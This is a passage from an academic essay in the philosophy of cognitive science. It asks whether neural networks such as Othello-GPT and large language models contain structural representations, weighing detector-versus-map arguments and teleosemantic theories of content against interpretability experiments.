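Shea does not require decoupling. He grants that the most obvious cases of representation involve it, but holds that the same kind of explanation works in simpler cases without it and applies equally to deep neural networks. The disagreement matters for any network that responds only to its current input.

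### The frog and the asteroids

Williams turns Shea's account into two questions an experimenter could ask about a language model. The first, *causal sensitivity*, is whether later processing responds to the relation among the vehicles. The second, *success relevance*, is whether the system does better at its task when that relation matches the world more closely.

A correspondence can meet the causal sensitivity condition without being relevant to success. Williams imagines a frog whose brain has patterns of activity, and the distances between them happen to match the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. The frog's brain may well be sensitive to the distances between its own patterns. But the asteroids have no bearing on whether the frog catches flies, so the match explains none of its success.

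Many interventions on networks do not test whether later layers respond to a *relation* between activations, still less whether that relation has to match something outside the network. They show that an activation affects the output, which can happen even if later layers do not respond to how it relates to other activations.

To judge which correspondence is relevant to success, Shea suggests comparing how much performance would suffer if each one became less accurate. In one experiment, people learned to transform a drawing of a bird into another bird with different legs and a different neck. Distances between their patterns of brain activity matched how similar the birds were on both features together. Similarity on both features is the best candidate because performance would suffer most if that match became less accurate. It would suffer less if the match with leg length alone became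 less accurate, and hardly at all if the match with overall image size did.

This test requires a standard of success. For a language model, success might be predicting the next word or giving a true answer, and the choice depends on how one thinks training gives a system its tasks.

### From Poland to Warsaw

Williams's main evidence for causal sensitivity comes from Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*. They studied language models with 124 million to 176 billion parameters on simple relational tasks, including naming capital cities, changing words to upper case and putting verbs into the past tense. Each prompt contained a worked example, such as France and its capital, Paris, followed by a new case to complete, such as Poland.

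Partway through processing, the model's activations favoured the answer "Poland". Certain layers then added a vector that changed the answer to "Warsaw". Merullo and colleagues found that feedforward layers, which process the activation pattern at each word separately, typically made this addition. When they added the vector from the Poland example while the model was processing other prompts, its answer changed from "China" to "Beijing" and from "Somalia" to "Mogadishu".

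The intervention often moved the right city up the model's ranking of possible next words without changing the final answer. These cases are included in the 63% of capital-city cases where it had an effect, so it produced the right capital in less than 63% of cases. In the other 37%, it had no effect. The failure rate was lower on other tasks, such as forming the past tense.

Researchers had known since 2013 that they could take the vector for "king" in a simpler language model, subtract the vector for "man", add the one for "woman", and get a vector close to the one for "queen". Merullo and colleagues showed that language models sometimes do such arithmetic themselves.

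The finding also implies something about geometry. Write $h(x)$ for the activation pattern that leads the model to answer $x$, and $o$ for the added vector. If the same vector works for both countries, then:

$$h(\text{Poland}) + o \approx h(\text{Warsaw}), \qquad h(\text{France}) + o \approx h(\text{Paris})$$

Subtracting one from the other gives:

$$h(\text{Warsaw}) - h(\text{Paris}) \approx h(\text{Poland}) - h(\text{France})$$

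Adding a single vector can take each country to its capital only if the capitals are arranged roughly like a shifted copy of the countries. Where the copy is poor, the addition will give the wrong city or a point that matches nothing in particular, which might explain some of the failures.

Even so, it is doubtful that the model responds to a relation. A layer can add $o$ to whatever it receives without detecting how Poland differs from France, or Paris from France. Williams acknowledges this gap and hypothesizes that the model computes the offset from France to Paris in the worked example, then applies it to Poland. In that case, a relation between two vehicles would be an input to the processing. Alternatively, a question about capitals might trigger a vector that the model learned in training.

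An experiment could distinguish these possibilities by changing the activation for "Paris" in the worked example to alter its offset from "France". The model's answer about Poland should change if it calculates the offset, and stay the same if it uses a stored vector.

Shea's theory gives another reason for caution, because it distinguishes relations that represent something from mere steps in a computation. A model's step from "Poland" to "Warsaw" relies on Warsaw being the capital, but the model may not have a state that represents this fact and that it could use in other computations. The links between a rat's place cells do count as representing on his theory, because the rat's brain uses them to compare whole routes.

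Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, offers a more direct argument that these models respond to relations. An attention head, the component that moves information from one word to another, calculates how relevant word $j$ is to word $i$ by multiplying their activation patterns together:

$$\text{score}_{ij} = (W_Q x_i) \cdot (W_K x_j)$$

Here $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the two patterns, and the matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ contain learned weights. The score depends on both patterns at once, so it measures a relation between vehicles. Mallory contrasts this with older recurrent networks, which compress all earlier input into one pattern and have no such operation. Language models therefore have an operation that could exploit relations between vehicles. But the matrices transform both patterns before the comparison, so attention may not depend on the distances that researchers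 use to draw their maps. Someone who finds a map still has to show that an attention head, or something else in the model, responds to the distances on that map.

### Moving a point or changing the shape

Williams proposes testing success relevance by changing the geometry of a model's activations. An experimenter could make the activations more closely match either the true relation between countries and capitals or the statistics of text, and see which change improves performance. The two sometimes differ, since "Australia" probably occurs more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra".

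Williams describes a 2023 experiment by Chen and colleagues that gives some evidence that language models exploit such a correspondence. They trained probes to read latitude and longitude from two language models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. They then pushed each city's activation towards or away from the position that matched its true coordinates and asked the model which country the city was in. Pushing activations away made the answers much worse, while pushing them closer helped only slightly, perhaps because the models were already near their best.

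This is evidence that accurate coordinates help the model, but each prompt named only one city, so the model may have used each city's position separately, like a bee following one dance. Shifting every city's activation by the same amount in the "north" direction would be a useful control. The distances between cities would stay the same, so processing that relied only on those distances should be unaffected, while processing that used each position separately should place every city too far north.

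A more recent intervention takes into account the shape that activations form. *The World Inside Neural Networks* (2026), from Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, describes a small network trained to predict the next image of a car in a valley from the current image and a push to the left or right. The activations for different positions of the car lie along a curve, with neighbouring positions next to each other.

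When the experimenters moved an activation along a smooth curve fitted to the string, the car in the predicted image moved smoothly up and down the hill. The predicted image became garbled when they instead moved the activation in a straight line between two points on the curve. Sometimes the straight line crossed another part of the string, and the car jumped to the position corresponding to that part.

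Goodfire's experiment shows that the curve is a better guide than a straight line to what the network can process, and it is good evidence that an activation's position along the curve controls the car's position. But the experimenters moved a point along the curve without changing the curve's shape. We would expect the same result if later layers convert each point into a picture separately, without comparing it with its neighbours. Bending or stretching the curve on this task would not show whether the network uses relations between points, because each point would produce the wrong picture either way. Testing this requires a task in which the network has to combine several positions, such as judging which of two cars is higher up the hill.

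### The four conditions applied to Othello-GPT

Othello-GPT has an advantage over these examples because a legal move depends on several squares at once and the network encodes all 64 squares in a single activation pattern.

Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg found similar codes for neighbouring squares, so the similarities among the codes match the layout of the board. Gładziejewski also requires the network's success to depend on this structural resemblance, and we don't yet know whether it does. To find legal moves, the later layers have to combine squares that lie in a line. They might do so by using the similarity between the squares' codes. Or training might have set suitable weights for each line separately, in which case the similarity would contribute nothing to the network's success. The edits don't show which is true, because they changed the discs on the squares without rearranging the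 squares' codes. The presence of attention heads doesn't show it either, because these compare the activation patterns for different moves, not different squares within one pattern.

**Action guidance.** Othello-GPT comes closest to meeting this condition. Its only action is to assign probabilities to moves, and editing the board code changes those probabilities to fit the altered board. Its success also depends on the board, because the synthetic games consist of random legal moves, so the best prediction gives probability to all the legal moves and none to the others. The main qualification is that, late in the game, the network seems to have other ways of finding some legal moves.

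**Decouplability.** The network makes each prediction in a single pass from the list of moves to an output. Weak decouplability requires that the board code have no causal contact with the board. In a sense it has none, because the moves produce both the current position and the board code, and the position does not cause the code. But this seems too easy a way to meet the requirement, since the network has the moves available throughout the pass and they completely determine the position. The edits that set the board code to unreachable positions show that later layers can work from a code that no list of moves would produce, but the experimenters put that code there. Nothing in a single pass corresponds to trying out a move on an internal board before choosing it.

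If someone feeds each predicted move back in as the next input, Othello-GPT can generate a game that nobody is playing. The whole system then has no contact with an independent board, as strong decouplability requires. But it still isn't planning, because each move it generates is already its action, whereas Gładziejewski's car uses its miniature track to compare possible actions before it performs one. A separate program could have the network generate several continuations and pick the best. It would be more plausible to say that this larger system uses the board code offline.

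**Error detection** is the most doubtful condition. The training algorithm compares the network's prediction with the actual next move and adjusts the weights. This resembles Gładziejewski's car, which compares predicted sensor readings with actual ones. But the comparison takes place outside the network and stops when training ends. The adjustments also change only how the network encodes future boards, without correcting its encoding of the current board.

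In Li and colleagues' experiment, a layer restored an edited disc before the network had produced any output. No failed action prompted the change, although it might look like error correction within a single pass.

Step-by-step generation does not supply the missing feedback. If Othello-GPT generates an illegal move, the move joins the list. Its only tokens are squares, so no input can mark the move as illegal. Playing against an opponent could help, because an opponent's move to which the network had given a very low probability would be a sign that its board code was wrong. Its attention heads could in principle compare the surprising move with stored activations from the previous step, but the board probes and edits do not test whether they do. Generating a game without an opponent therefore strengthens the case for decoupling but removes the only likely source of feedback.

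By Gładziejewski's standard, Othello-GPT clearly uses its board code to guide action, may or may not exploit a structural resemblance, and probably fails the error-detection condition. Because he does not treat each condition as necessary, the network could fail one and still have representations. By Shea's standard, the outcome depends mainly on whether later layers use relations among the squares.

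### Objections to S-representation

The neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker argue that only whole living creatures represent, guess or decide, so it makes no sense to say that a part of the brain does. The same reasoning would rule out representation in a layer of a network. Defenders of the idea that parts of a system can represent reply that science often extends a word to a new domain when it finds the same pattern there. For example, "rotate" means the same thing when applied to molecules as when applied to planets. A component that does what a map does can likewise count as a representation, even though no person reads it. This reply depends on a good description of what a map does, which the four conditions are meant to provide.

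Someone could accept the project and still object that the four conditions don't pick out anything special, because a detector with a few additions could meet them too.

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin deny that resemblance by itself produces content, because one thing can resemble another closely or loosely without being right or wrong about it. Lee and Calder's three conditions can be used to answer this objection. If a rat reaches its goal when its internal map fits the maze and gets lost when the map doesn't, then calling the map accurate or inaccurate identifies a real pattern that explains the rat's behaviour. Anyone who thinks that only people's conventions can create genuine content may use another word for this property, and the explanation will work just as well. But this answer comes close to Richmond's view that there is no further fact about whether the map *really* represents.

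A related worry is what makes a map about one maze when it matches many other things equally well. Structuralists can borrow an account of functions from teleosemantics, or they can follow Gładziejewski and say that the content is whatever would have to be true for the system to succeed.

Other critics accept that S-representations are possible but doubt that the best theories of cognition contain any. They point to dynamical models, which describe how a brain, body and environment change together, using equations with no terms for representations. Such models have done well with rhythmic limb movements. One study also used a dynamical analysis of people's movements to predict when they would find a better way of solving puzzles about gears. Defenders of S-representations reply that such equations can describe *how* a brain realises a map, so the two approaches need not compete. The objection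 is unusually clear for artificial networks, because researchers have the exact equations for every unit in Othello-GPT, and these predict each output perfectly. Researchers still explain the outputs in terms of the board because the equations do not make it easy to see why the outputs are nearly always legal moves.

Finally, people who agree on the best theory of a system can disagree about whether the parts it describes are representations. On one influential theory, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects its expectations. Some philosophers regard these expectations as a model of the world, while others regard them as built-in biases that push the brain towards certain responses. Similarly, some critics doubt that the rat's brain uses sequences of place cells to compare routes. Defenders accept that no general argument can settle such cases and that each requires a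 close look at the mechanism. For Othello-GPT, that means finding out how the later layers use the contents of individual squares to identify a line of discs that makes a move legal.

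## A map, or a collection of detectors?

Ramsey accepted S-representations as genuine representations but rejected detectors, which he called receptors, because he thought a detector only relays a cause. Several philosophers have since argued that detectors meet every condition structuralists place on S-representations. If they are right, structuralists must either count a thermostat's metal strip as a representation or stop counting the rat's internal map as one. The same problem arises for Othello-GPT. A linear probe classifies each of the 64 squares separately, and it could do so equally well if the network contained 64 unconnected detectors instead of a map.

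### The cricket and the bat

Many bats hunt with ultrasound, and some crickets have evolved ears sensitive to it. Artiga imagines a cell in such an ear with only two states, on and off, which fires 50 times as fast when it is on. Ultrasound, in his example, has a frequency 20,000 times higher than ordinary background noise. If we map "on" to ultrasound and "off" to ordinary noise, the relation between the two firing rates corresponds to the relation between the two frequencies. This is a structural correspondence, though a very small one, and the cricket relies on it to escape from bats.

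Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, argues that the point holds for detectors in general. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A detector's states vary reliably with the states of what it detects.
2. Where one thing varies reliably with another, relations among the states of the first match relations among the states of the second. Otherwise nobody could use the first to measure the second.
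3. Evolution, learning or a designer gives the detector its place in a system because its states help the system deal with what it detects.
4. An S-representation is a structural correspondence that causal links maintain and that guides a system's behaviour towards the thing represented.
5. Detectors are therefore S-representations.

Step 4 follows the psychologist C. Randy Gallistel, whose account Morgan considers the strongest version of the structural view. Morgan defends step 2 against the objection that a map is much richer than a switch. A car's oil light, Morgan argues, is as much a measuring instrument as its fuel gauge, even though it makes fewer distinctions.

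A series of springs illustrates the same point. One spring stretches by a centimetre for every gram added, so each length corresponds to a weight. Another stretches only at every second gram, another only at every fourth, and so on, up to a spring that stretches just once, at 100 kg. The last spring is a switch, but it is hard to say where in the series structural correspondence ends. Morgan accepts that a switch and a map differ in degree, but he thinks this difference affects how much something can represent, not whether it represents at all.

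Gallistel counts the circadian clock as a structural representation, and it also qualifies as a representation under Dretske's theory of indicators. The clock is a biochemical mechanism that oscillates about once every 24 hours, and daylight keeps it in step with the Earth's rotation. A Somalian cavefish that evolved without sunlight has a "clock" with a 47-hour period. This clock regulates the fish's metabolism but tracks nothing outside the fish, so it doesn't qualify as a representation under either theory.

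Morgan thinks philosophers who contrast maps with detectors have in mind the mental models people use to remember, plan and imagine, which work even when what they are about is absent. Plants also have structural representations by Gallistel's standard, so that standard cannot explain what is special about mental models. Morgan does not conclude that brains lack representations.

### A smoke alarm that meets all four conditions

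Facchin, in *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge*, argues that some detectors meet even Gładziejewski's four conditions. He also assumes, with Ramsey, that detectors do not represent. If both claims are right, meeting those conditions is not enough to make something a representation.

Structural resemblance is easy to find. For example, a thermostat's metal strip grows longer as the room gets hotter. Facchin argues that every detector also exploits a resemblance, because its states must follow the same order as the events it detects. If the temperature goes from cool to warm to hot, the strip's states must follow in that order, or the thermostat will malfunction.

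This shows less than Facchin needs. If the strip is in the right state at every moment, its states come in the right order, and disturbing that order makes at least one state wrong. The thermostat depends on each state being right when it occurs, but no part of it has to compare earlier states with later ones.

His examples for the other two conditions are more convincing. One robot had to keep a moving target in view. When it lost the target, a touch-sensitive unit that fed its own noisy output back into itself made the robot spin round and search. A detector therefore guided behaviour towards something the robot had no causal contact with. Another robot compared each sensor's reading with the reading predicted from its other sensors. The mismatch drove its motors, which is a simple form of error detection using only detectors.

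Facchin then describes an imaginary smoke alarm. In some fires, heavy toxic smoke stays near the floor, where a ceiling detector cannot register it. An engineer therefore adds a capacitor, which charges while the detector registers a fire and then keeps the alarm ringing for a while after the fire is out. A longer fire produces both more charge and more heavy smoke, so the charge indicates how much smoke remains, even though the alarm never touches that smoke. A timer and a heat sensor silence the alarm if the temperature does not rise, so the device can correct a mistake. Facchin says the capacitor now meets all four conditions but is only a battery that keeps the alarm ringing.

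A structuralist could reply that the capacitor is more than a battery, because its charge has to drain at about the rate the smoke disperses for the alarm to stop at the right time. The draining charge is then a very simple simulation of the smoke, and an engineer explaining why the alarm stops when it does would have to mention that the two rates match. Whether this makes the charge a representation depends on the judgement Ramsey left to intuition, and intuitions clearly differ here.

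### The scrambled thermostat

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, reply to Morgan that resemblance plays a different role in maps than in detectors. They rely on an interventionist theory of causation, on which X causes Y if, in some circumstances, changing only X would change Y. Here X is how closely a vehicle resembles its target, and Y is how well the system performs.

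Gładziejewski and Miłkowski argue that a rat's success in a maze depends on the match between the maze and the rat's internal map. Altering the map changes the rat's route, but the rat will still find the food if someone rearranges the maze to suit. So nobody can work out from the map alone whether the rat will succeed. This is their reply to the objection that only the vehicle has causal effects, since an experimenter changes a rat's performance by altering its brain. They add that more resemblance isn't always better, because a map with too much detail takes too much effort to use.

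They then imagine a thermostat whose strip takes scrambled shapes, so that its shape at 33 °C is more like its shape at 17 °C than its shape at 34 °C. The thermostat works as well as before, as long as each shape still sets the furnace correctly. The resemblance between shapes and temperatures therefore contributed nothing to how the original thermostat worked, whereas a scrambled map would send its user to the wrong place.

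Critics can reply that the scrambled strip still has the right structure if each shape is interpreted by how the furnace responds to it. This brings back Newman's problem, because the responses create the relation. Shea blocks the reply by requiring that the relation exist independently of later processing. Without some such requirement, every system that works would contain a map.

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski also point to a difference in what controls behaviour. One person crosses a city by turning left at a familiar church and right at the second crossing, so the surroundings determine each turn. Another follows satellite navigation, whose instructions depend partly on a stored map. Similarly, processes inside the system can change an S-representation, which can therefore stand for future or merely possible events. But this difference alone cannot separate maps from detectors, since a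 circadian clock can keep time for days without daylight. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski agree that internal control is not enough and that the system must also exploit a resemblance.

### Artiga's five definitions

Artiga thinks the two sides are partly talking past each other, because "exploiting a structural correspondence" can mean several things. As before, let V be a relation among vehicles and H a relation among things in the world. Write $\{v_m, V\}$ for the vehicles together with V, and $\{h_n, H\}$ for the things together with H. On his weakest definition, $\{v_m, V\}$ is a structural representation in a system S if and only if:

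- $\{v_m, V\}$ structurally corresponds to $\{h_n, H\}$; and
- this correspondence explains how S uses the vehicles $v_m$ to succeed at some task F.

Each later definition is stricter.

| Definition | Change from the one before | Example that satisfies it |
|---|---|---|
| DEF1 | (starting point) | The cricket's on–off cell |
| DEF2 | S uses $\{v_m, V\}$, so the relation as well as the vehicles | A bee's learned link between a colour and nectar |
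| DEF3 | Some component of S is sensitive to V, and this is part of the explanation | Cells that respond when two other cells fire in step |
| DEF4 | S performs different mathematical operations on the vehicles | An animal's comparison of a stored view with its current view |
| DEF5 | S can use the vehicles offline, when current input is not driving the process | A rat's place cells |

Artiga distinguishes DEF1 from DEF2 by asking whether a system would do better or worse if the match between V and H became stronger or weaker. Suppose a drug makes the cricket's cell fire 100 times as fast when on as when off, instead of 50 times, but the cell still comes on only for ultrasound. The cricket will escape as often as before, so its success doesn't depend on the relation between the two firing rates. Morgan's argument establishes DEF1 for such a cell, but not DEF2.

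Even a brain area laid out like a map can fail DEF2. In the primary visual cortex, neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring parts of the visual field. This may be because these cells need strong connections with each other, and short connections save energy. If that is the only reason for the layout, moving the cells around while keeping their connections would leave vision unchanged. Othello-GPT's similar codes for neighbouring squares could likewise be just a by-product of economical coding.

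The bee satisfies DEF2 because its success depends on whether a link between two of its internal states matches a link between two things in the world. If a child paints all the flowers in a garden pink, bees that learn to associate pink with nectar there will do badly once the paint has gone, whereas bees that learn to associate yellow with nectar in a field of sunflowers will keep finding food. But no part of the bee's brain needs to register how strong the link is. The link only passes activity from one state to the other, and Artiga notes that such a mechanism may be no more than two connected detectors.

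DEF3 requires a component that responds to the relation. On one hypothesis, the brain marks yellow and round as properties of the same object by making the cells for each fire in sync, and other cells detect this synchrony. But the relation always means the same thing, that the properties belong together, so for DEF4 Artiga turns to animals that find food by comparing a remembered view with the current one. The comparison may involve averaging and subtracting vectors, and the difference indicates how far the animal still has to go. Place cells can also be used offline, since a rat can mentally rehearse a route before taking it.

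Artiga concludes that none of the five definitions clearly picks out the distinctive kind of state structuralists want, one that represents *because* the system exploits a structural correspondence. DEF1 and DEF2 admit detectors or pairs of detectors. The stricter definitions exclude them, but then the added features, rather than the correspondence, may explain why a state counts as a representation. Offline use, for example, already seems a good reason to call something a representation, whatever correspondence it relies on. Artiga also doubts that the added features form a natural group. A circadian clock can run offline without any rich set of operations, and rich operations have no obvious connection to offline use.

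His argument that the added features matter, rather than structural correspondence, relies on maps and simple detectors both exploiting that correspondence. But by his own test, the cricket exploits only a match between single states and single conditions, while the rat exploits a match between relations. Since only the rat exploits the property that structuralists care about, the comparison does not show that this property is unimportant. The bee is a harder case for structuralists because it exploits a match between relations without having anything much like a map.

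### What the rule of flanking requires

Othello is a good test case because its rules refer to lines of squares. Let $s$ be a square, $d$ one of the eight directions and $s + d$ the next square in that direction. Leaving aside moves that would run off the board, the rule is:

$$\text{legal}(s) \iff \text{empty}(s) \,\wedge\, \exists d\, \exists k \ge 1:\; \text{yours}(s+d) \wedge \dots \wedge \text{yours}(s+kd) \wedge \text{mine}(s+(k+1)d)$$

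No single square settles whether a move is legal, which might suggest that the network has to use relations among squares. But a list of fixed rules would also work. Leaving out the four centre squares, which are never empty, only 960 combinations of starting square, direction and length fit on the board. One unit could handle each combination. If the detectors for the squares give 1 for yes and 0 for no, a unit for the shortest kind of line could compute:

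$$\max\big(0,\; \text{empty}(s) + \text{yours}(s+d) + \text{mine}(s+2d) - 2\big)$$

The result is 1 if all three conditions hold and 0 otherwise. A network with 960 such units would find every legal move without containing any general notion of a line.

In such a network, only the wiring reflects that B4 lies next to C4, because some units take input from both squares. By Artiga's definitions, this resembles the bee. Here V is the relation "feeds the same unit" and H is "lies on the same line". If someone rewired the units so that V matched H less well, the network would make more illegal moves, so the network arguably meets DEF2. But V is just the way the components respond to the squares, and no component responds to V itself, so the network fails DEF3. It also fails Shea's independence requirement.

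A different network might use the codes for the squares. A single learned operation could turn the code for any square into the code for the square to its east, and repeating that operation would trace a line. Later processing would depend on how the codes relate to one another, as DEF3 requires. Othello-GPT's orderly square codes make this possible, but they do not show that the network uses them this way.

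### A bag of heuristics

Evidence on how Othello-GPT computes its moves mostly suggests a collection of detectors rather than a map. *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics* (2024), an analysis posted online, examined individual units in the network's feedforward layers and found that many behaved like separate rules about a small part of the board. Some helped to update the board. For example, if a certain square has just received a disc and certain neighbouring squares are occupied, discs on that line probably now belong to the other player. Others responded to a local pattern that makes a particular move legal and raised the probability of that move. A single board-updating rule can be wrong, but the network adds up the effects of many rules. The analysis could not rule out a more general algorithm working alongside them. Piecemeal rules would also explain why, late in the game, legal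 moves are often readable before the complete board is.

However, a unit's responses do not always show what it does in the network. Morgan describes a 1988 network trained to work out the shape of objects from their shading. Some of its units responded like the edge detectors of the visual cortex, but their role was to extract curvature. Likewise, a unit in Othello-GPT that seems to apply a rule about three squares might contribute to a calculation that can only be understood by looking at many units together.

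The piecemeal account fits two results that otherwise look like strong evidence for a model, though both count against the idea that the network memorized games. When Li, Hopkins and colleagues withheld one opening from training, the remaining games still contained short lines of discs all over the board. A network that had learned rules for those lines would have passed the test easily. It would probably also have handled the edits to unreachable boards, because those boards still consist mostly of familiar local patterns.

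A more revealing experiment would train a network without any games in which a disc changes colour along one chosen line, such as part of the top edge. A network with a general operation for tracing lines should still handle that line, but one with a separate rule for each line would never have learned the rule for it.

A network that follows piecemeal rules may still contain and use a board code. Goldstein and Levinstein reject the claim that memorisation and shallow shortcuts fully explain what language models do, and here the shortcuts seem to depend on the board. Some rules can update the code for each square, and others can then take that code as input. The analysis is much stronger evidence against a compact, general version of the rules of Othello inside the network than against a representation of where the discs are.

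### Different routes to the same position

Vafa and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, devised tests that need no access to a network's activations. Players can often reach the same position through different sequences of moves. Once they have done so, exactly the same continuations are legal, however the game got there. For a sequence $s$, let $L(s)$ be the set of all legal continuations, including long ones. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a classic result about formal languages, allows us to define states by their continuations:

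$$s \text{ and } s' \text{ lead to the same state} \iff L(s) = L(s')$$

The *compression* test checks whether the network allows the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state. The *distinction* test checks whether, after sequences that lead to different states, the network allows the continuations that tell those states apart. Longer continuations matter because two different boards can have the same legal next moves. In Connect Four with very tall columns, for example, a network that always allowed every column would almost never suggest an illegal move, even though it kept no record of the game.

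The experimenters trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The networks nearly always gave valid directions, and a probe could usually recover the current junction from their activations. But they did badly on the new tests, and the street map implied by their directions contained impossible roads, some of which passed over others. This incoherence made it harder for the networks to handle detours. When forced detours replaced just 1% of turns, one network's share of correctly completed journeys fell from nearly 100% to about two-thirds. A network trained on random journeys coped much better, probably because it had seen a wider variety of routes.

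In their Othello experiments, a network trained on synthetic games did well on both tests, while one trained on championship games did badly, although both almost always produced legal moves. The difference may partly reflect the networks' different tasks. Good players avoid many legal moves, so a network that predicts their play should give those moves a low probability. It will then score lower on a test that treats low probability as rejection. But the success of the network trained on synthetic games is good evidence that it treats a position the same way whatever moves led to it.

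*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa et al., 2025) tests which distinctions a network relies on when it learns a new task. Its *inductive-bias probe* gives a trained network a few examples of a task whose answers depend only on the state of the world, then examines how the network answers for other inputs. If the network has organised what it learned around that state, it should give the same answer for inputs that share a state and be able to give different answers for inputs that do not.

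One network learned to predict planetary orbits very accurately. The experimenters then trained it further on examples of the forces on the planets, but its force predictions did not follow Newton's law of gravity. When they looked for a formula that fitted these predictions, they found different, physically meaningless laws for different samples of solar systems. The Othello networks tended to group boards that allow the same next moves. When trained further to output the whole board, a network often got the colour of some discs wrong, yet the board it produced allowed the correct next moves.

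This last result supports the worry that the networks studied by Yuan and Søgaard align only because they all encode legal moves. It does not overturn the linear probe results on the original Othello-GPT, because the activations can contain the board state even if the network does not use it most readily when learning a new task. Further training also changes the weights, so the inductive-bias probe measures what a network is disposed to learn next, which may differ from what it uses to predict moves.

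Good behaviour is also limited as evidence of a world model, because a system can behave well without one. Li and colleagues point out in their 2025 paper on world models that a program could predict noughts and crosses perfectly by looking up each sequence of moves in a table, but that calling the table a model of the game would be unhelpful. A complete table would also pass the compression and distinction tests. Passing these tests therefore shows only that a network's outputs are coherent, though failing them is a reason to doubt that it has a coherent model.

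### From features to a model

Several accurate representations do not become a larger representation just because they are next to each other. A car's dashboard can show speed, fuel and engine temperature accurately, but it doesn't connect the readings, so a driver can't use it alone to work out how driving faster would affect the fuel. Similarly, Facchin says that placing a map of Sydney north of a map of Rome does not create a map of where the two cities lie.

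A model also makes it possible to reason about the representation in place of the thing itself, which Swoyer calls surrogative reasoning. Othello-GPT does a little of this if its later layers compute legal moves from its encoding of the board. A fuller case would be computing the next board from the current one. The network may not do that even when it plays a whole game, because at each step it can work from the complete list of moves instead of updating the board it computed before.

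This kind of reasoning is useful only if the model is coherent, because conclusions about a position should not depend on the moves that led to it. The synthetic network seems to meet this standard for ordinary positions. A model should also support conclusions about cases that never occurred in training. The edits produced new boards, but they did not require the network to apply the flanking rule to a kind of line that was absent from training. A network with 960 separate rules could represent every disc correctly, pass both coherence tests and never play an illegal move, and still have no rule for the longer lines on a board with a ninth row.

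## Consumers, functions and training

A network with 960 separate rules could get every disc right, but "right" presupposes a standard, which a match between activations and squares does not supply. Teleosemantic theories base this standard on functions. A damaged pineal gland that cannot secrete melatonin is malfunctioning because secreting melatonin is still its function. Similarly, according to these theories, an internal state can be wrong about the world because the state, or whatever uses it, has a function that it can fail to perform.

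On most of these theories, an item's function is the effect for which selection favoured earlier items of its type. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) calls this the etiological theory of functions. On this theory, functions depend on history, so they imply nothing about what anyone ought to do. Items of a type can also lose a function that earlier ones had. Selection once favoured the forelimbs of penguins' ancestors for flying, but penguins' flippers no longer have that function.

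### From the consumer to the content

Ruth Millikan developed the best-known version in a 1984 book and a 1989 article called "Biosemantics". She treats every representation as a message from a *producer* to one or more *consumers*. Selection or learning has fitted the producer and consumers to work together. For example, when a beaver senses danger, it slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers hear the slap and dive for cover. The first beaver is the producer and the others are the consumers. Inside an animal, the producer might be a sensory system and the consumer a motor system.

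To find out what a splash means, Millikan works backwards from the consumers:

1. Identify the consumers' *proper function*, the effect that explains why such consumers survived and spread. For the beavers' response to splashes, this is escaping from danger.
2. Consider the past occasions on which the response had that effect, and ignore the rest.
3. Work out what explains the success on those occasions. Millikan calls the circumstances that this explanation has to mention *Normal conditions*.
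4. Find the Normal condition to which the splash corresponded, namely danger at the place and time of the splash. That is its content.

"Normal" is capitalised to distinguish it from "usual". Few sperm ever fertilise an ovum, but those few explain why there are still sperm. Similarly, a splash could mean danger even if most splashes were false alarms, as long as the true ones saved enough beavers. If a harmless falling branch startles a beaver into slapping its tail, the splash still means danger, so it misrepresents the situation. In *Teleosemantics* (2016), David Papineau similarly holds that a monkey's alarm call is true in circumstances where the hearers' response would help them survive.

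Millikan also requires a single rule that maps a whole set of signs onto conditions in the world. If the splash happens at another place or time, it means danger at that other place or time. Honeybee dances need a richer rule. Suppose, to borrow an example from Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, that two seconds of vertical waggling correspond to nectar 400 metres away in the direction of the sun. If distance is proportional to time, a dance lasting $t$ seconds at an angle $\theta$ from the vertical has this content:

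$$m(\theta, t) = \text{nectar } 200t \text{ metres away, at an angle } \theta \text{ from the sun}$$

The rule gives content even to a dance that no bee has performed before.

The consumer and structural theories overlap here, because the rule that maps dances to places is a structural correspondence. But the bees act on one dance at a time, so Millikan does not require them to exploit that correspondence in the structuralists' sense. On Shea's reading of her theory, the functions alone fix the content.

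### Food, or something small and dark?

Frogs snap at small, dark, moving things, which are often edible in the wild. It is not obvious what the signal that triggers the snap represents.

For Millikan, the consumer of the signal is the frog's prey-catching system, whose function is to feed the frog. The frog's ancestors fed themselves by snapping when food was in front of them, so the signal means that there is frog food here now.

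Fred Dretske tried to repair the receptor notion that Ramsey criticised, and he started from what causes a state. A state R *indicates* a condition C if C holds and, under suitable background conditions, R guarantees it, so that $P(C \mid R) = 1$. A state therefore cannot indicate a condition that doesn't hold. To allow for error, Dretske proposed in 1986 that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating, since it may fail to perform that function.

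Dretske's test case was a bacterium that dies in oxygen-rich water. Tiny internal magnets align it with magnetic north, which guides it down to mud with little oxygen. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacterium may swim up into oxygen-rich water and die. We could say that the magnets misrepresent where the safe mud is, or that they correctly represent the local magnetic field. The bacterium detects the mud only by detecting the field, so selection for detecting one was also selection for detecting the other. Dretske concluded that determinate content requires an ability to learn new ways of detecting the same thing. By that standard, an inborn signal with a fixed set of triggers, like the frog's, has no determinate content. He later seems to have dropped this as a general requirement.

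On Karen Neander's account, a visual signal means whatever the visual system was selected to respond to. Selection can only favour a sensitivity that a system has, and a frog's visual system responds to size, darkness and movement but not to nutritional value. The frog's signal therefore means that something small, dark and moving is there. It does not mean that a certain pattern of light is reaching the eye, because responding to the light was selected only as a means of responding to the object.

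| What the frog snaps at | Millikan: "frog food here" | Neander: "something small, dark and moving here" |
|---|---|---|
| A fly | correct | correct |
| A small dark pellet drifting past | wrong | correct |
| An experimenter's hand, after brain damage | wrong | wrong |

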